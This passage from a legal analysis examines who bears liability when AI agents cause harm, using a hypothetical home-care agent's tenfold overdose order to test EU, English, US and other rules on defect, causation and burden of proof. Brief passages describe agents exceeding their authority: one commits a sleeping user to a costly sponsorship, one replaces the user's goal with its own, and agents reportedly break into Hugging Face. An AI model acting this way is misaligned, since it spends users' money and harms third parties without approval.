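|---|---|---|
| A person controls each step and uses the AI as a tool | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| A person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained, and the user if they controlled or approved the means |
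| The AI gives advice and a person acts on it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the AI hid its uncertainty, or the person if they ignored clear warnings |
| The agent replaces the person's goal with another | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer, for a defective design |

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so it belongs in the second row, and his general request should not count as approval of such a large payment. The home-care order belongs there too, since the agent was pursuing the goal it had been given. Yao would also require an agent to get confirmation before any high-risk act, which would include this order.

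Under this scheme, an agent's decision can break the causal chain between the harm and a user who never approved the decision, but it does not do so for a company whose design allowed the decision. The home-care company both set the goal and deployed the agent, so it could not avoid responsibility by claiming to be only a user.

The comparison with contractors is doubtful, however. A client can often avoid liability for a contractor's carelessness, but the victim can then sue the contractor, whereas nobody can sue an agent. Yao would make the developer or deployer liable instead, but a user could then reduce their own risk of liability by supervising the agent less. Yao would hold users partly responsible if they knowingly gave an agent blanket authority, though this may not cover users who simply paid no attention. The last row has a separate problem in the United States, where courts often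 refuse to treat software as a product, as Mukherjee and Chang point out.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

Jurors may want to assign an AI agent a share of the fault even if the law does not. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people reassign that share when they can no longer blame the agent. The study recruited 199 people in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and gave each of them two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

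About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Three of them gave the same first answer in the manuscript case but revised it differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Revision that gives the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Revision that scales up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
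| Revision that shifts fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Many American states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's percentage of fault. On a $100,000 loss, the last revision would cut the compensation from $90,000 to $75,000, although the victim's conduct had not changed.

Participants had blamed the AI in 97 individual judgments. In 71 of these (73%), the victim, the user or both ended up with more fault than if the deployer had absorbed the AI's whole share. Scaling up everyone's share explains much of this, but in 26 of 95 judgments (27%), the victim or user received more fault than scaling would give them. The victim received this extra fault in 13 of the 26.

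These figures probably overstate the problem. The kidnapping and weight-loss cases, which supplied about a quarter of the 97 judgments, were designed so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm, so moving fault to the user or victim there could be correct. The study also had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so some changes may reflect participants changing their minds. And participants decided alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate.

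Nguyen and colleagues then explained rules under which a small change in fault percentages has a large effect on compensation, such as one that gives nothing to a victim with any fault, and a live calculator showed the results. Participants crossed the relevant threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that learned only rules without thresholds. Those who crossed it and gave a reason cited the facts of the case, not the money. So jurors may be unlikely to correct a shift of fault just because they can see what it costs the victim.

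As a partial remedy, Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting the victim recover full compensation from any careless deployer or user. This would protect a victim when fault shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim, as could happen to the home-care patient if jurors thought that patients should check the dose on the label.

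## Presumptions of defect and causal link

The home-care patient could be right about what counts as a cause, and right that the agent's choice does not break the chain of causation, but still lose for lack of evidence. A presumption helps by letting a court accept a fact the patient cannot prove on the basis of one the patient can. The European Union relies heavily on this tool in its new product liability rules, and the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has proposed a version of it.

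### Inference, presumption and reversal

Suppose the patient can prove only that the agent ordered ten times the right dose. A judge might infer that the agent was defective, because a well-made ordering system does not normally make such mistakes. English and American courts have long reasoned this way under the name *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for example when a barrel falls from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The judge may draw this inference but does not have to.

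A rebuttable presumption removes that choice once the patient proves the fact that triggers it. Under a full reversal of the burden, the patient need not prove any triggering fact, and the defendant must disprove the disputed fact from the start.

| | What the claimant proves first | What the court does next | Who loses if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted inference | Facts that suggest the conclusion | May accept the conclusion | Claimant |
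| Rebuttable presumption | The fact that triggers the presumption | Must accept the presumed fact unless the defendant rebuts it | Usually the defendant |
| Full reversal | Nothing on this point | Must accept the fact unless the defendant disproves it | Defendant |

The EU's Court of Justice distinguished inference from presumption in a 2017 case against the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur. A man had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research neither proved nor ruled out a link. The court allowed French judges to infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short interval and the lack of family history. But it prohibited rules requiring them to find causation whenever certain facts were present.

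The table includes the word "usually" because legal systems differ on what a rebuttal requires. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case normally requires the opponent only to produce some contrary evidence. The claimant must then persuade the court as before. In Germany, a party facing a statutory presumption must normally prove the opposite. This puts a German defendant in much the same position as a full reversal of the burden of proof would, except that the claimant must first prove the facts that trigger the presumption.

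### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. An agent that went on sale in 2025 would normally fall outside the new presumptions. A later update could bring it under them, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as reaching the market on the date of the modification. If the home-care agent received a new model in 2027 that created risks nobody had originally assessed, the patient could argue that it had become a new product, but a routine bug fix would not be enough.

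A directive takes effect through national statutes, and the law firm CMS notes that member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. If a country misses the deadline, the patient cannot rely on the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The patient's lawyer should therefore look first for the national statute. These statutes should vary little between countries, because member states may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive.

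The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Information is not a product, so the publisher of the outdated dosing page is not liable under these rules, even though the page was a factual cause of the overdose. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt. If the home-care company had built its agent on a model exempt in this way, the company could be liable for the model's defects even though the model's developer would not be.

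The directive places liability mainly on manufacturers, so the patient's position depends on who built the agent:

- If the home-care company developed the agent for its own use, it counts as the manufacturer.
- If it bought a finished agent, the seller who developed it is the manufacturer. The home-care company is then only a user, and the patient must sue it for negligence without the directive's presumptions.
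- The model supplier can be liable as the manufacturer of a component, if the model was defective and made the agent defective. It escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the agent manufacturer's instructions.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the whole amount from any of them.

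Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. Pure financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability. The financial consequences of a covered injury do count, so the home-care patient could recover lost wages. The man in Yao's example, whose agent committed him to an expensive sponsorship, could not use these rules. Many agents spend money, sign contracts or change company records, and the directive excludes most of the harm they could do.

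### When the court must presume a defect

Article 10 of the directive leaves the ordinary burden of proof on the claimant and then lists the exceptions.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard is easier to apply to a cracked brake disc than to an AI agent. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues that AI products frustrate the usual assessment because they exhibit "behavior", whereas traditional products have static conditions. Product liability law has no standard of behaviour for products, although courts can hold people and companies to such standards.

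The directive addresses part of this problem in recital 32, one of the numbered explanations that precede its binding articles. According to the recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The patient must still show how much safety the public can expect from an agent that places thousands of correct orders and then makes one serious mistake.

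The court must presume a defect in three situations, one of which is the defendant's failure to disclose relevant evidence. Another is when the claimant proves that the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. For example, a law might require software that orders medicines to reject doses above a set maximum. If the patient proved that the home-care company's check had no maximum, the court would presume that the agent was defective. A breach of a rule on protecting patients' passwords would not have this effect, because that rule guards against a different risk. The lack of a legally required logging function can also count as a breach.

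The remaining situation is an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. The patient would say that a tenfold dose is just as obvious a malfunction. The company might reply that the agent worked as designed, since it found a page and followed it, and that only the page was wrong. That reply seems weak, because the public expects a safe order and does not care which part of the system failed. But the patient would find it much harder to show that a dose 20% too high was an obvious malfunction, since doctors might disagree about whether it was wrong. The patient must also prove that the malfunction caused the damage, so this presumption helps only with proving the defect.

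Under Recital 30, a court may also find a product defective without examining it, if it belongs to the same production series as a product already proven defective. The Court of Justice accepted this reasoning in a 2015 case about pacemakers, where patients could not reasonably wait to see whether their own device would fail. Copies of software are more alike than pacemakers, so one successful claim about a version of the home-care agent could help every later patient harmed by that version. It would help less against the model supplier, because agents built on the same model have different instructions, tools and checks, and the supplier would deny that they form one series.

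### When the court must presume the causal link

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Suppose the patient has shown that the automated check was defective because it ignored the size of the dose. A dose check exists to prevent overdoses, so the court should presume that the defect caused the overdose. The patient would not have to prove that the model copied the figure from the page, or that a working check would have stopped the order. If the defect were a security hole that exposed patients' addresses, an overdose would not be typical of it and the ordinary burden of proof would remain.

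The article applies where a claimant has "established" the defect, but its wording leaves open whether a presumed defect is enough. If it is, the patient could combine two presumptions without directly proving either the defect or the causal link. The court would presume the defect from the company's breach of a safety rule, and the causal link from damage typical of that defect.

Under Recital 47, courts should decide what is typical "based primarily on similar cases". A newly released agent has no similar cases, at least if the court describes them narrowly. An agent may never before have injured someone by copying a dose from an outdated web page, but wrong medicine orders by human doctors and pharmacists have long caused injuries. The patient will prefer the broad description and the company the narrow one, as they would in arguing about foreseeability.

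A broad description works for the home-care agent because the agent has a narrow job and the check had a specific fault. It works badly for a general-purpose assistant that can access its user's email, bank account and front-door lock. If the alleged defect is "too little supervision", almost any harm would be consistent with it, so a court that presumed causation on that basis would hardly be testing whether the defect caused the harm.

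Test runs could replace a history of real accidents, but only if the court considers how often such damage is caused by the defect, rather than how often the defect causes damage. In a hypothetical randomised test, serious overdoses follow 30 of every 100,000 orders with a broken check and 1 of every 100,000 with a working one. The company could argue that the broken check does not typically cause overdoses, since they follow so few orders. Yet the defect multiplies the risk by 30, so when an overdose does occur with a broken check, the lower bound from Tian and Pearl's formula gives a probability of at least about 97% that the defect made the difference (1 − 1/30). The wording of recital 47 supports the patient, because it refers to whether the *damage* is typically caused by the defect. The patient's claim could depend on this distinction, since failures of widely used agents will often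 be rare.

### Excessive difficulties

Article 10(4) covers claimants who have received the defendant's evidence and still cannot prove their case. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions hold:

1. The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
2. The claimant shows that the point is likely to be true.

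Recital 48 lists machine learning as a complex technology and gives, as an example of a complex causal link, one that would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must give arguments for the excessive difficulties but need not prove them, or explain which features of the AI system make the link hard to establish. Otherwise, claimants who could not understand the system would be unable to show that they faced such difficulties.

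Suppose the home-care company hands over a complete log. The patient can see the outdated page, the draft with the tenfold dose and the check's "passed" result, but not why the model relied on the page. If the patient alleges a defect in the model, explaining its output would require interpreting billions of weights, and a court could readily find that excessively difficult. The automated check, however, may be an ordinary program that any competent engineer can read, so a court might decide that the patient should hire an expert. This rule may therefore help the patient more against the model supplier than against the company that wrote the check.

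The directive gives no figure for "likely". Recital 48 says that the usual national standard "often calls for a high degree of probability" and that insisting on it would undermine the right to compensation, so the threshold must be lower than full conviction. The German patient whose evidence makes causation 70% likely loses under the official standard but could win under the directive, unless the company rebuts the presumption.

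An Irish patient would gain less. Ireland is a common-law country, so if "likely" means a probability above 50%, the patient would have to prove as much under Article 10(4) as before. An Irish court could choose a lower threshold, but the article does not require one.

Defendants can also object that the court may presume both the defect and the causal link if the claimant shows that each is likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the model was defective and, if it was, a 60% chance that the defect caused the overdose. The chance that both are true is only 36%, so the company could have to pay even though the claimant's account is probably false. The directive justifies the presumptions on the ground that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better placed to resolve the doubt. This is persuasive when the manufacturer can find out what happened, but much less so when the model is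 as opaque to the manufacturer as it is to the patient.

The drafters stated in recital 48 that they did not intend this rule to fully reverse the burden of proof. The company has nothing to disprove until the patient's evidence reaches some minimum. For example, test results of 30% with the suspected defect and 20% without it do not show that the link is likely, so without other evidence, no presumption arises and the claim fails. Under a full reversal, the same patient would win unless the company proved that the defect made no difference.

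### How a defendant could rebut

The company can try to prevent a presumption from arising by showing that the damage is not typical of the defect or that the patient's difficulties in proving the case are not excessive. A detailed log supports the second argument, because a patient who can follow the run step by step has less reason to object that it is too complex. But the same log may give the patient enough evidence to prove the case without a presumption.

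Once a presumption applies, the company has to disprove the presumed fact. The best evidence would concern this particular patient. A blood test might show that the medicine never reached a dangerous level and that another drug caused the injury. Or the company might show that a working check would still have passed the order, because it compared each dose with the patient's record, which contained the same typing error.

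Test statistics alone will rarely allow the company to disprove causation. On the balance of probabilities, it would have to bring the probability of necessity (PN) below 50%. Tian and Pearl's upper bound, (1 − *p0*)/*p1*, falls that low only if *p0*, the overdose rate without the defect, is more than 50%, because *p1*, the rate with it, cannot exceed 100%. The agent would have to overdose patients in most runs even without the defect, and nobody would sell such an agent. Rates of 30% with the defect and 28% without it are consistent with any PN from 7% to 100%, so they do not prove that the defect hardly matters.

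The company can avoid this result by persuading the court that the defect never prevents an overdose. PN then equals its lower bound, which is 7% in this example. The assumption is reasonable for a dose check, because a broken check is unlikely to prevent an overdose. It is harder to defend for a fault in the model, as it was for the outdated page. When neither side can explain the model, the side that bears the burden of proof is likely to lose. A presumption moves that risk to the company, but the model remains unexplained.

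Article 11 of the directive also contains defences that apply even when the defect and the causal link are established. Under one of them, the company avoids liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. A model supplier might raise this defence because nobody can inspect the weights for a dangerous tendency, but it should fail if ordinary testing would have exposed the tendency, even if nobody could have explained it. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of product.

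Blaming the publisher of the dosing page would not help the company, because another party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the company's liability for a defective product. The company might still argue that the patient should have read the label, since the patient's own carelessness can reduce that liability.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

These presumptions do not help a patient who sues a company for carelessly using a defective agent. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let national law define fault and determine which kinds of loss are recoverable, so it could also have covered some of the financial losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes.

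Article 4 of the proposal contained a presumption that was narrower than it first appears. It concerned only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The claimant had to meet three conditions:

1. The defendant had breached a duty of care meant to protect against the damage that occurred.
2. It was reasonably likely that this fault had influenced the output.
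3. The output had given rise to the damage.

Suppose the home-care company had bought its agent and then ignored instructions to keep the dose check switched on. The patient would first have had to prove that carelessness, although a court could have presumed it if the company defied a court order to disclose evidence. The court could then have presumed that the carelessness led the agent to order ten times the right dose. The patient would still have had to prove that the agent's order led to the injury, which is not difficult with a medicine label and a hospital record.

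The remaining link could be much harder to prove with other agents. The proposal's wording suits a system that produces one output, such as a credit score. An agent produces an output at every step, and later steps or other companies' systems may change what happens next. If a careless setting affected only the agent's choice of search terms, a presumption about that output would leave the patient to prove how the search led to the overdose. The Product Liability Directive's presumption is more useful here because it covers the entire causal link between defect and damage.

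The proposal further limited the presumption for AI systems that EU law does not class as high-risk, applying it only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise.

The proposal never got far in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Several governments doubted that Europe needed it on top of the new product liability rules and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. Some were also reluctant to let the EU alter national rules on fault and proof. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal there, opposed the decision. The withdrawal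 was also part of a wider drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Members of the Parliament argued over the directive's withdrawal again on 22 October 2026, and the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, were divided. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call junk and hold the manufacturer liable for. She wanted a liability act that would also cover AI testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

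Neither argument fully addresses the gap. AI products that injure someone will soon be subject to the same EU liability rules as other products, without any new act. The withdrawal removed help for people who suffer other kinds of loss or who need to sue a careless user. The AI Act sets requirements for companies and lets authorities fine them, but it does not give an injured person a claim for compensation. Stanciuc reports that Kokalari also led the Parliament's work on a package that delayed a core part of the Act. Nobody can breach a safety requirement before it applies, so the delay also postpones any presumption of defect that would depend on such a breach.

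Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. A company harmed by such an attack cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive. This gap is a better argument for new legislation than the phone charger, though a law covering only cyberattacks would not help someone whose careless insurer or landlord relied on a faulty agent.

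### The Law Commission's proposal

In England and Wales, the home-care patient would have difficulty bringing a product liability claim. The *Consumer Protection Act* 1987 defines a product as "any goods or electricity", which fits badly with an agent running on a remote server. The patient would probably have to sue for negligence and prove fault.

The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026, provisionally proposes to extend the Act to software and AI systems, including those supplied digitally. For cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties", it also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a mechanism for sharing risk. The Commission says the few reported cases under the Act suggest that claimants can face significant obstacles in proving both defect and causation, especially in complex technical disputes.

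This differs from the EU approach in two ways. The Commission's list of key proposals includes a presumption of defect but no separate presumption of a causal link. An English patient could therefore rely on a presumption that the agent was defective but still have to prove that the defect caused the overdose, unless the risk-sharing mechanism covers causation. The "exceptional" standard could also be harder to meet than the EU's "excessive" one. If nobody can explain any large model, a defendant might argue that failing to explain this one is not exceptional.

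Risk-sharing may nonetheless suit English law better than a copy of Article 10(4). English claimants, like Irish ones, might gain little from a rule that lowered the standard to "likely", but dividing the loss could help a patient whose evidence falls just short. For example, a court might award 40% of the damages for a 40% chance that the defect caused the injury, although the Commission's list does not commit it to this method. If the rule also applied above 50%, it would leave some claimants worse off, because a patient with a 70% case now recovers full damages.

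The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to legislate.

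## Shifting the burden of proof to the defendant

The EU directive's presumptions help only in product liability claims. In other claims, courts and legislatures have sometimes moved part of the burden of proof to the defendant. Many of these rules shift only the burden of proving fault, so the home-care patient could benefit from one and still lose on causation.

Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, for example, courts presume that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a statute designed to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. The Supreme Court of California explained in a case about failed brakes that defendants can rebut the presumption by proving that they did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done. Suppose a statute required ordering software to enforce a maximum dose, and the home-care company's check had no maximum. The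 court would presume that the company was careless, but the patient would still have to prove that a maximum would have stopped this order.

### Accidents that suggest negligence

Under *res ipsa loquitur*, a judge may infer carelessness from the accident itself. The Supreme Court of California's *Ybarra v. Spangard*, decided in 1944, gives three conditions:

1. Such accidents do not ordinarily happen unless someone was negligent.
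2. Something under the defendant's exclusive control caused the accident.
3. The claimant did not voluntarily contribute to it.

Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in 1939 and woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder. He eventually could not lift the arm, and two doctors attributed this to a physical injury. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses treating him had hurt him, or how. The defendants argued that none of them had controlled everything that touched him. The court answered that each had controlled some possible cause at some point, and placed "the burden of initial explanation" on all of them.

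According to the California Court of Appeal's *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949), the second trial ended in judgment against every defendant, even though members of the surgical team had testified that they saw nothing that could have caused the injury. By analogy, a company might not be able to rebut the inference merely by saying that nobody can explain its model.

*Res ipsa loquitur* does not formally reverse the burden of proof. California now treats it as a presumption that requires the defendant only to produce evidence. But in a case like Ybarra's, the claimant does not have to identify the careless act, so the inference covers causation as well as fault.

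The home-care patient would struggle most to show that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence. A pharmacist who orders ten times the right dose has probably been careless, but an agent can make the same mistake at random, even if a careful company built and tested it. The requirement depends on how often carelessness causes such accidents, so their rarity alone does not satisfy it. The same is true of typical damage under the EU directive.

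The hypothetical rates used earlier were 30 serious overdoses per 100,000 orders with a broken check and 1 with a working one. Suppose that every broken check is due to carelessness and that companies with working checks were careful. If 10% of orders pass through broken checks, 100,000 orders produce an average of 3 overdoses from broken checks and 0.9 from working ones, so carelessness accounts for 77% of the overdoses. If only 1% of orders pass through broken checks, it accounts for 23%. It accounts for half when the share of orders passing through broken checks is about 3%, and a patient is unlikely to know whether the industry's share is higher or lower than that.

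The patient can make a better argument from the size of the error. Companies know that models make random mistakes, so reasonable care includes a check that catches the dangerous ones. An ordinary program can easily catch a tenfold overdose, so if one gets through, someone was probably careless about the check. The argument would not work for a dose 20% too high, because a well-made check might miss it.

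Control is another difficulty. The home-care company chose the agent, its instructions and its check, so a court could treat it as in control even though another company built the model. But unlike Ybarra's doctors and nurses, the model supplier never had the patient in its care. The Supreme Court of California also limited its decision to unusual injuries that patients suffer while unconscious during medical treatment. The home-care patient knew as little about the agent's run as Ybarra did about his operation, but would need a court to extend the rule.

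### Several possible wrongdoers

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a Supreme Court of California case, two hunters shot at a quail and one hit a third hunter in the eye. Both had fired in his direction from 75 yards away, and nobody could tell whose pellet it was. Because there was a 50% chance that either hunter had fired it, the injured man could not prove his case against either. The court held both liable for the whole loss unless one could prove that the other had fired the shot.

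This rule shifts the burden of proof on causation but not on fault. The claimant must still prove that every defendant was careless and that one of them caused the injury. The patient does not need the rule in the original home-care case, because the outdated page and the failed check were both but-for causes. But suppose the company sent each order at random to one of two suppliers' models and did not record which one. If both suppliers had carelessly released models that misplace decimal points, the case would closely resemble *Summers*. If only one had been careless, the rule would not apply, because the careful supplier's model might have made the mistake. The patient would therefore have to prove that both suppliers were careless, even though nobody can fully explain either model.

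In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California adapted the rule to a whole industry. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone sold to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and she could not identify the one that supplied her mother. The appeal concerned only five of them, so the responsible company might not have been among them.

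The court modified the *Summers* rule. It required Sindell to sue companies that together had sold a "substantial" share of the drug. Each would then pay a part of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the dose in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

Market share is a reasonable basis for dividing damages among makers of identical drugs, but AI models make mistakes at different rates. For example, three suppliers might handle 60%, 30% and 10% of a company's orders, with models that cause 1, 4 and 4 serious overdoses per 100,000 orders. Under a market-share rule, the largest supplier would pay 60% of the damages, although its model causes only about 27% of the overdoses (0.6 of the 2.2 per 100,000 orders overall). A fairer division would also need to use the error rates.

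English law has gone further for one disease. In the House of Lords' *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), workers had inhaled asbestos dust in several jobs and developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Lord Bingham listed six conditions, which come down to four:

1. Each employer had a duty to protect the worker from asbestos dust because of the known risk of mesothelioma.
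2. Each breached that duty, and the worker inhaled too much dust in both jobs.
3. The worker developed mesothelioma, and the court could effectively rule out every cause except dust at work.
4. Because of the limits of science, the worker could not prove which employer's dust was responsible.

In *Fairchild*, the workers won without passing the but-for test. The court allowed them to prove an increased risk instead, and did not require the employers to disprove causation. CMS's *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development* reports that the judges accepted this as rough justice and the least unjust outcome. The Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* reports that Lord Nicholls urged "considerable restraint" in relaxing the usual test.

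In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma the same year. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the rule to a single employer that had added only 18% to a worker's asbestos exposure from the general environment. Courts still award proportional damages for other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a family sought full damages for a lung cancer, but the Court of Appeal allowed only damages proportional to the defendants' shares of the risk.

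These rules would help the home-care patient if the overdose rate were 30% with a fault in the model and 20% without it. Tian and Pearl's lower bound on the probability of necessity would then be 33%, too low for the ordinary standard of proof. But because the fault increased the risk, the patient would recover full damages under the mesothelioma rule and a third of them under a proportional rule.

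An English court would probably not extend *Fairchild* this far. In *Barker*, the House of Lords noted that it had already narrowly refused to extend a similar principle to medical negligence in general. An unreadable model resembles a disease whose cause science cannot trace, but a missing log is different because the company could have recorded what the agent read. A court might also be unable to rule out other causes, such as a typing error in the patient's record.

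### Breaches that destroy the proof

In June 1961 a father and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool in Palm Springs. Nobody saw it happen. State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or a sign warning that there was none, and it had done neither. The Supreme Court of California's *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) required the motel to prove that the missing lifeguard had not caused the deaths. The court relied on three facts:

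1. The motel had negligently failed to provide a lifeguard.
2. The evidence strongly suggested that a competent lifeguard would have saved both swimmers, who were alone in a small pool.
3. A lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the motel's own breach had deprived the family of proof.

The court thought this a stronger case for shifting the burden than *Summers*. The hunters in *Summers* were careless in where they aimed, and it was uncertain whose shot hit the plaintiff only because they happened to fire at the same time. A pool owner can foresee that, without a lifeguard, there may be no witness to how a swimmer drowned.

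A serious breach does not by itself shift the burden of proof. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), three men attacked a courier at a crime-ridden complex of 28 apartment buildings, which usually had guards only at night. Nobody caught the men, who could have been tenants with keys, so the courier could not show that guards or locked gates would have stopped them. The Supreme Court of California refused by four votes to three to shift the burden, and the majority wrote that even a "flagrant" security failure would not justify doing so.

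A broken dose check is more like the missing lifeguard than the missing guards, because every order had to pass through it and a working check would easily have caught a tenfold dose. A duty to "supervise" a general-purpose assistant is more like guarding a large apartment complex, because nobody can say which of the assistant's many acts a supervisor would have stopped.

A missing log fits *Haft* less well because a lifeguard can save a swimmer as well as describe the accident, while a log can only help explain the overdose afterwards. The patient would need to prove that the company had a duty to keep the log and that some other breach, such as a broken check, could have caused the injury. In *Sindell*, the court refused to apply *Haft* because the passage of time, rather than the drug companies' negligence, was the main reason nobody could identify the maker. A company that deleted its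 logs after a lawful retention period could make the same argument.

The English case of *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010) is a closer match. A man who had worked on the company's ships lost some of his hearing, and the company had breached its duty to measure the noise on board. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant whose breach makes proof difficult risks adverse findings, and that the judge should assess the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The burden of proof formally stays with the claimant, who would still lose with no evidence. In the home-care case, a judge taking this approach might prefer an expert's finding that the check lets tenfold doses through to the company's assurance, unsupported by records, that the check was working that day.

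Germany has written similar rules into section 630h of its Civil Code, which has governed medical treatment since 2013. On fault, if a provider did not record a medically necessary step, or did not keep the record, the court presumes that the provider never took the step. On causation, if a provider made a gross error that is generally capable of causing the injury that occurred, the court presumes that it did. German courts define a gross error as a clear breach of established medical rules that is no longer understandable and simply must not happen.

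The patient could combine these rules. If the company has no record of a dose check, the court would presume that no check was made. If sending medicine orders without a check is a gross error, the court would also presume that this omission caused the overdose. The patient would rely on the company's decision to let orders go out unchecked, so the model's random mistake would not have to be anyone's gross error.

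Section 630h may not cover a company that only orders medicines. But in 2017 Germany's Federal Supreme Court applied the principle about gross errors to a home emergency-call service whose staff heard only moaning on the line and did not get the caller medical help. A home-care company has a comparable responsibility for its patients' health.

### Statutes on AI and personal data

New technology statutes also differ in what they require the defendant to prove. Article 69 of China's Personal Information Protection Law makes a company liable for harm from its misuse of personal information unless it proves that it was not at fault. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly presumes fault. Brazil's AI bill originally presumed fault for lower-risk AI and imposed strict liability for high-risk AI. The text the Senate passed in December 2024 instead requires the judge to reverse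 the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage, or if the way the AI works makes proof excessively difficult.

| Rule | Status | What moves | What the claimant must still prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Article 69 | In force since November 2021 | Fault | Infringement, damage and causal link |
| GDPR, Article 82 | In application since May 2018 | Fault | Infringement, damage and causal link |
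| Brazil's AI bill, Senate text | Passed by the Senate in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 | Any requirement for liability, including causation | The disadvantage or the excessive difficulty |

The Chinese and European rules would rarely help the home-care patient. They apply if the agent misused personal information, for example by relying on another patient's weight, but an outdated page of dosing guidance is not personal information. Even where they apply, the patient must prove that the misuse led to the overdose.

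Brazil's Senate text would help much more, because a model's opacity could itself be grounds for reversing the burden of proof on causation. But a Brazilian patient may not need it, because the country's Consumer Defence Code already allows a judge to reverse the burden if a consumer's claim is plausible or the consumer is at a disadvantage.

Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's 2022 proposals "half-hearted" and recommended general presumptions of fault, defect and causation for smaller companies and for AI that is not high-risk. Medical AI would be subject to strict liability, which removes the need to prove fault but does not by itself establish what caused the injury.

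### Paying for harm one did not cause

The main objection to reversing the burden on causation is that companies would pay for harm they did not cause. The majority in *Saelzler* gave this reason for leaving the burden on the courier. Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that a drug company could have to pay even if it had probably played no part in the claimant's injury. He added that neither side could show whether a particular company had caused the injury, so moving the burden would effectively decide the case.

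The ordinary rule also produces errors. Lord Phillips pointed out in *Sienkiewicz* that under the balance of probabilities some defendants pay for damage they did not cause, and others escape liability for damage they did. The size of these errors depends on how much the fault raises the risk.

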